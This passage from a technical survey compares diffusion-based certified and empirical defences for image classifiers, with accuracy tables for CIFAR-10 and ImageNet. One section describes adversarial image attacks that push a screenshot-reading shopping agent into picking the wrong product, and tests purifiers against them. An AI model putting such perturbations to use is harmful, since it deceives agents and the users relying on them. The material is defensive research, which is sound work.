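| 0.5 | 64.0% | 73.0% | 71.6% | 73.1% |
| 1.0 | 35.8% | 53.8% | 50.8% | 54.0% |

The extra steps help Wide-ResNet far more than the transformer. Wide-ResNet had trained only on CIFAR-10, while the transformer had first trained on a much larger collection and handled blurred images better. These figures are for single noisy copies and are not certified accuracies. Certifying an image with this sampler would also require 35 times as many runs of the denoiser.

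### Certified accuracy with ready-made models

For ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues combined a 552-million-parameter diffusion model with BEiT, a transformer that labels 88.6% of clean photographs correctly. They tested 1,000 photographs with 10,000 noisy copies of each, and denoised each copy in one step.

| σ | Clean accuracy | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
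| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The 71.1% at a radius of 0.5 is 14 points above the best earlier result from any method. The paper's reported 30-point gain over denoised smoothing is relative to the 41% that Lee reached in 2021 with an earlier denoiser of the same general kind. The gain over Salman and colleagues' 33% is 38 points.

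The denoiser explains only part of the improvement, because BEiT is also a much better classifier than the ResNet-50 that Salman and colleagues used. CIFAR-10 results help separate the two effects. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) tested a diffusion model with ResNet-110, the classifier that Salman and colleagues used on CIFAR-10.

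| Denoiser | Classifier | Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Salman and colleagues, classifier hidden | ResNet-110 | 20% |
| Salman and colleagues, classifier known | ResNet-110 | 41% |
| Diffusion model | ResNet-110 | 45.2% |
| Diffusion model | Wide-ResNet | 55.7% |
| Diffusion model | Vision transformer | 63.0% |

With the same classifier, the diffusion model's certified accuracy is only about four percentage points higher than that of a denoiser trained through that classifier. Better classifiers add another 18 points. But the diffusion model had no access to the classifier, and a custom denoiser trained without that access reached only 20%, less than half the diffusion model's certified accuracy.

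The pipeline's advantage disappears at large radii. On ImageNet at a radius of 3, its certified accuracy is 13.1%, compared with 23.4% for the best method that trains the classifier on noisy images. Carlini and colleagues suspect that under very heavy noise the denoiser produces features of the wrong class.

They also asked why a diffusion model used for a single step should beat an ordinary denoiser. They trained seven versions on CIFAR-10 with different ranges of noise and measured the transformer's accuracy on the denoised images. These are the results for four kinds of training:

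| Noise in training | Tested at σ = 0.25 | Tested at σ = 0.5 | Tested at σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the tested level | 79.0% | 60.1% | 35.5% |
| 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 | 81.6% | 68.1% | 43.0% |
| Everything from 0 to 1 | 84.0% | 71.6% | 46.0% |
| The full range of a diffusion model | 85.5% | 72.3% | 44.8% |

Training the diffusion model on other noise levels as well improved its results at every level tested. But the blind version of DnCNN, trained on a range of noise levels, did slightly worse than the versions trained for a single level. One possible reason is that this diffusion model is much larger, with 50 million parameters compared with about half a million for DnCNN. Another is that the diffusion model receives the noise level as an input, while blind DnCNN has to infer it.

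### The error that the denoiser leaves

Rearranging step 5 shows what remains after denoising:

x̂ = x + σ(z − ẑ)

Any error in the estimated noise stays in the denoised image, multiplied by σ. Hedayatnia and colleagues tested 3,000 CIFAR-10 images and found that the distance between the clean and denoised versions grew steadily with σ. The classifier therefore receives images unlike those it trained on, a mismatch known as covariate shift.

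Carlini and colleagues reduced the mismatch by fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images. For Wide-ResNet, this raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from 55.7% to 63.8%. Hedayatnia and colleagues argue that random noise seldom produces the most damaging errors, so they search for them:

1. Draw random noise z, add it to a training image, denoise the result and classify it.
2. Compute the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to z, working back through the denoiser.
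3. Change the noise to z′ = z + η · sign(∇L), which increases the loss.
4. Denoise the image again with z′ in place of z, and train the classifier to give this version the correct label.

The denoiser stays fixed. On ImageNet, η is 0.05 and the search takes one step. The noise enters the image as σz, so changing z by η changes each pixel value by ση. At σ = 0.5, this is 0.025, or about 6/255. The method is therefore close to adversarial training with the fast gradient sign method, applied to noisy images with the gradient computed through the denoiser.

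The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet for the same classifier before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning on random noise, and after training on the worst cases.

| L2 radius | Pretrained | Random noise | Worst cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 68% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 54% | 59% | 64% |
| 1.5 | 40% | 49% | 56% |
| 2.0 | 30% | 39% | 40% |
| 2.5 | 23% | 32% | 38% |
| 3.0 | 13% | 22% | 29% |

The pretrained pipeline scores 62% at a radius of 0.5, well below the 71.1% that Carlini and colleagues reported with the same method. They got that result at σ = 0.25, which Hedayatnia and colleagues did not use on ImageNet. At σ = 0.5, Carlini and colleagues got 67.8%. Hedayatnia and colleagues also used a smaller classifier, with 87 million parameters instead of 305 million, and tested only 100 photographs, so their 62% has a margin of error of nearly ten points either way.

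For the same reasons, 74% is not evidence of a three-point improvement over 71.1%. The comparison within the table is fairer, but the gain from 68% to 74% is still only six photographs. The gain at large radii is more interesting because the ready-made pipeline had fallen behind there.

On CIFAR-10, methods without a denoiser still do better at small radii when every method uses ResNet-110. At a radius of 0.25, SmoothAdv, which trains the classifier on attacks against the majority vote, reaches a certified accuracy of 74.9%, compared with 69.6% for the worst-case method. At 0.5 the two are close, at 63.4% and 62.8%, and at 1.0 the worst-case method is better, at 46.6% compared with 39.6%.

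SmoothAdv's figures come from a version trained with extra data. At radii 0.25 and 0.5, Carlini and colleagues list 67.4% and 57.6% for the version without it. MACER, which also uses no denoiser or extra data, reaches 71.0% and 59.0%, so the lead remains at 0.25 but not at 0.5. A larger classifier, the vision transformer fine-tuned on denoised images, reverses the order at both radii, with 79.3% and 65.5%.

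### A noise level for each image

Some images can still be classified correctly under heavy noise, while others are misclassified after even a little, so a fixed σ is too large for some images and too small for others. Choosing σ separately for each image undermines the guarantee, because the smoothing theorem compares noisy copies of the original and attacked images made with the same σ. If an attacker's change also alters the choice of σ, the theorem no longer applies.

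Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, solve this by certifying the choice of σ as well:

1. A small network votes on which σ to use, based on many noisy and denoised copies of the image. The smoothing theorem gives a radius R₁ within which this choice can't change.
2. The pipeline classifies new copies with the chosen σ, which gives the usual radius R₂ for the label.
3. The certified radius is the smaller of R₁ and R₂.

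For any perturbation shorter than both radii, the pipeline uses the same σ as for the original image, so the ordinary guarantee holds. Each vote is allowed a 0.05% chance of error, which keeps the total chance of error at 0.1%.

A diffusion model suits this method because one network handles every candidate σ. The ImageNet results show what the flexibility costs:

| L2 radius | Fixed σ = 0.5 | Fixed σ = 1.0 | σ chosen for each image |
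|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64.4% | 47.8% | 60.6% |
| 1.0 | 52.4% | 37.4% | 48.0% |
| 1.5 | 34.8% | 29.4% | 33.6% |
| 2.0 | 0% | 24.0% | 17.0% |

The new method avoids the drop to 0% at a radius of 2, but the fixed σ = 0.5 does better at radii up to 1.5, even though the new method's classifier had extra fine-tuning. Sun and colleagues report gains of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at the three smaller radii, but these are relative gains over an earlier method that also chooses σ for each image. A defender who knows which radius matters should pick the best fixed σ for it.

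### Purification without a guarantee

Certification requires classifying thousands of noisy copies of an image. Adversarial purification takes less computation because it adds noise once, removes it with a diffusion model and classifies the result. Nie and colleagues introduced the best-known version, DiffPure, in 2022. It adds a moderate amount of noise and then removes it over many steps. The noise should mask the adversarial perturbation, and the diffusion model should then return an ordinary-looking image without it. The method doesn't guarantee a correct label, so the evidence for its robustness depends entirely on the strength of the attacks used to test it.

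Strong attacks on DiffPure were hard to run at first because the attacker has to follow the gradient back through every denoising step, which takes a lot of memory. DiffPure's original evaluation used the adjoint method, which saves memory but gives inexact gradients. Lee and Kim showed in 2023 that evaluating with this method can overstate robust accuracy. They ran the purifier with fewer, longer steps when computing the attack, which made more accurate gradients practical to compute.

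Nguyen and Ta collect results for DiffPure and for their own purifier, NADD. These are for CIFAR-10 with Wide-ResNet and an L∞ limit of 8/255, next to one of the best adversarially trained classifiers in their comparison:

| Attack | DiffPure | NADD | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.1% | 90.2% | 87.5% |
| Approximate gradient, averaged over noise | 81.5% | 85.2% | – |
| AutoAttack | 63.1% | 71.1% | 63.4% |
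| Projected gradient descent, averaged over noise | 46.8% | 59.5% | 66.0% |

DiffPure's accuracy ranges from 46.8% to 81.5%, depending on the attack. For DiffPure with a larger Wide-ResNet, *DBLP* (Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah, 2025) lists 42.2%, while Nguyen and Ta's comparison lists 51.1%.

The choice of attack also changes the ranking. Under AutoAttack, NADD beats adversarial training by almost eight points. But of the last two attacks, AutoAttack is the weaker against both purifiers, which are random, and the stronger against the adversarially trained classifier, which is deterministic. On each defence's lowest figure, adversarial training leads NADD by 63.4% to 59.5%.

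NADD adds much more noise than DiffPure. To keep the image recognisable, it pulls the denoising towards a point a short, random distance from the input image. The pull has to stop before the last step. When it didn't, accuracy under attack fell almost to zero because the purifier rebuilt the perturbation along with the image.

In the AutoAttack test on ImageNet, NADD scored 44.23%, compared with 38.7% for DiffPure, 42.2% for Lee and Kim's improved version of DiffPure, and 39.1% for the best adversarially trained classifier. NADD's lead over Lee and Kim's version is about eleven of the 512 test images. On CIFAR-10, an attack that averages over the noise lowered NADD's score by more than 11 points compared with AutoAttack, but Nguyen and Ta give no ImageNet result for that attack. They also leave attacks designed against NADD to future work. NADD's true robust accuracy on ImageNet is therefore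 probably lower than 44%.

### Purifying the pages that AI agents read

AI agents that use websites often work from screenshots, so anyone who supplies a picture to a page can try to mislead them. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested purifiers in this setting in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*. Their agent, built on the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, had to pick a requested product from a shop page showing five. The attacker altered the photo of a wrong product to make the agent choose it instead. Each colour value could change by up to 64/255, which is plainly visible, but people could still recognise the products. Without a defence, the attack succeeded on 43 of 60 pages.

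The table shows how often the agent still chose correctly. The adaptive attack followed the gradient through the defence for 60 steps and averaged over two draws of the noise. For the two defences marked with an asterisk, the results for both attacks come from only 20 pages.

| Defence | Clean accuracy lost | Oblivious attacks | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 3.0 points | 40.0% | 8.3% |
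| Gaussian noise of 16/255, not removed | 3.4 points | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Diffusion model, same noise level everywhere | 4.0 points | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| Divide-and-Conquer | 3.0 points | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Divide-and-Conquer, more noise | 5.3 points | 89.2% | 80.8% |
| SSNI* | 2.5 points | 45.0% | 30.0% |
| DiffCAP* | 1.0 point | 25.0% | 10.0% |

Divide-and-Conquer is a diffusion purifier that adds more noise to the areas the agent's model attends to and less elsewhere. Adaptive attacks nearly defeated JPEG compression and plain noise, but the three stronger diffusion purifiers kept more than half of their accuracy, and the version with the most noise lost only about eight points.

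Lin and colleagues treat these results as upper bounds. On 20 pages, they ran the attack for three times as long and added a restart. Accuracy fell from 95.0% to 80.0% with the single noise level, but only from 97.5% to 95.0% with Divide-and-Conquer. They did not report this longer test for the version that scored 80.8%. That score comes from 60 pages, so its margin of error is about ten points.

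SSNI shows the danger of relying on a noise detector. It uses the image to estimate how much noise to add, but attacks that made broad, smooth changes to a photo raised that estimate by only about 1%. Under oblivious attacks on all 60 pages, SSNI scored 56.7%, compared with 75.0% for a fixed noise level that had the same effect on clean accuracy.

Image resolution also affects accuracy. Diffusion models usually work at a fixed size, here 256 × 256 pixels, so some purifiers shrink the image first. Shrinking clean photographs lowered the agent's accuracy on questions about the text in them by 35.7 points. Running the same purifier on overlapping tiles at full resolution lowered it by 4.0 points.

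### What certification costs

The times below come from different graphics cards and image sizes, so only large differences mean much.

| Task | Images | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| NADD, one purification | ImageNet | 1.1 seconds |
| DiffPure, one purification | ImageNet | 4.1 seconds |
| Lee and Kim's version, eight purifications | ImageNet | 47 seconds |
| Certification with 10,000 copies | CIFAR-10 | 14 seconds |
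| The same, with σ chosen for each image | CIFAR-10 | 23 seconds |
| Certification with 100,000 copies | CIFAR-10 | About 2 minutes |

Purification is getting faster. Huang and colleagues train a diffusion model to finish in a few steps and report about 0.2 seconds per image.

Certifying ImageNet photographs takes much longer than certifying the small images of CIFAR-10. Carlini and colleagues report that one pass through the denoiser and classifier takes 1.5 seconds per image, with images in batches of 32. At that rate, 10,000 copies of one photograph would take more than four hours. If 1.5 seconds is instead the time for a whole batch, they would take about eight minutes.

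### Guarantees without a vote

Another kind of certificate needs only one run of the classifier and involves no chance. It limits how quickly the classifier's scores can change. Let m(x) be the gap between the score of the top label and that of another label, and suppose that this gap changes by at most K for each unit of L2 distance. An attacker has to close the gap to change the answer, so the other label can't win within a distance of:

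m(x) / K

The certified radius is the smallest such distance over all the other labels. For example, a gap of 0.8 with K = 1 gives a radius of 0.8.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built LipNeXt, a classifier based on this principle. None of its layers can increase the distance between two inputs, which is a stricter version, for classifiers, of the limit that Shukla and Nair put on their denoiser. Most layers rotate the features without stretching them. Hu and colleagues prove that, if a feature map wraps around at its edges, a filter applied to that map alone preserves all distances only if it has a single nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the map and possibly reverses its sign, so LipNeXt uses shifts instead of ordinary convolutions to combine information from neighbouring positions.

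With two billion parameters, LipNeXt certifies 22.4% of ImageNet photographs at a radius of 1, compared with 14.2% for an earlier classifier of this kind. LipNeXt's clean accuracy is 41.0%. Carlini and colleagues' pipeline certifies 54.3% at the same radius, with a clean accuracy of 77.1%.

Hu and colleagues argue that randomised smoothing is unsuitable where a guarantee must be absolute. Up to 0.1% of its certificates may be false, and each takes thousands of runs. They add that lowering the error rate would require many more noisy copies of the input. The increase seems modest, however, when the vote is unanimous. The lower bound on the winning class's probability is then α^(1/n), so doubling the number of copies n reduces the permitted error rate α from one in a thousand to one in a million without changing the radius.

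The stronger objection is the amount of computation certification requires, especially for a system that has to certify every image as it arrives. LipNeXt can certify an image in a single run, but its guarantee depends on precise arithmetic. The training method lets the rotations drift slightly and corrects them after each pass through the data, so a strict certificate has to allow for any remaining error. LipNeXt also replaces the target classifier, so it can't help a defender who has to protect an existing one.
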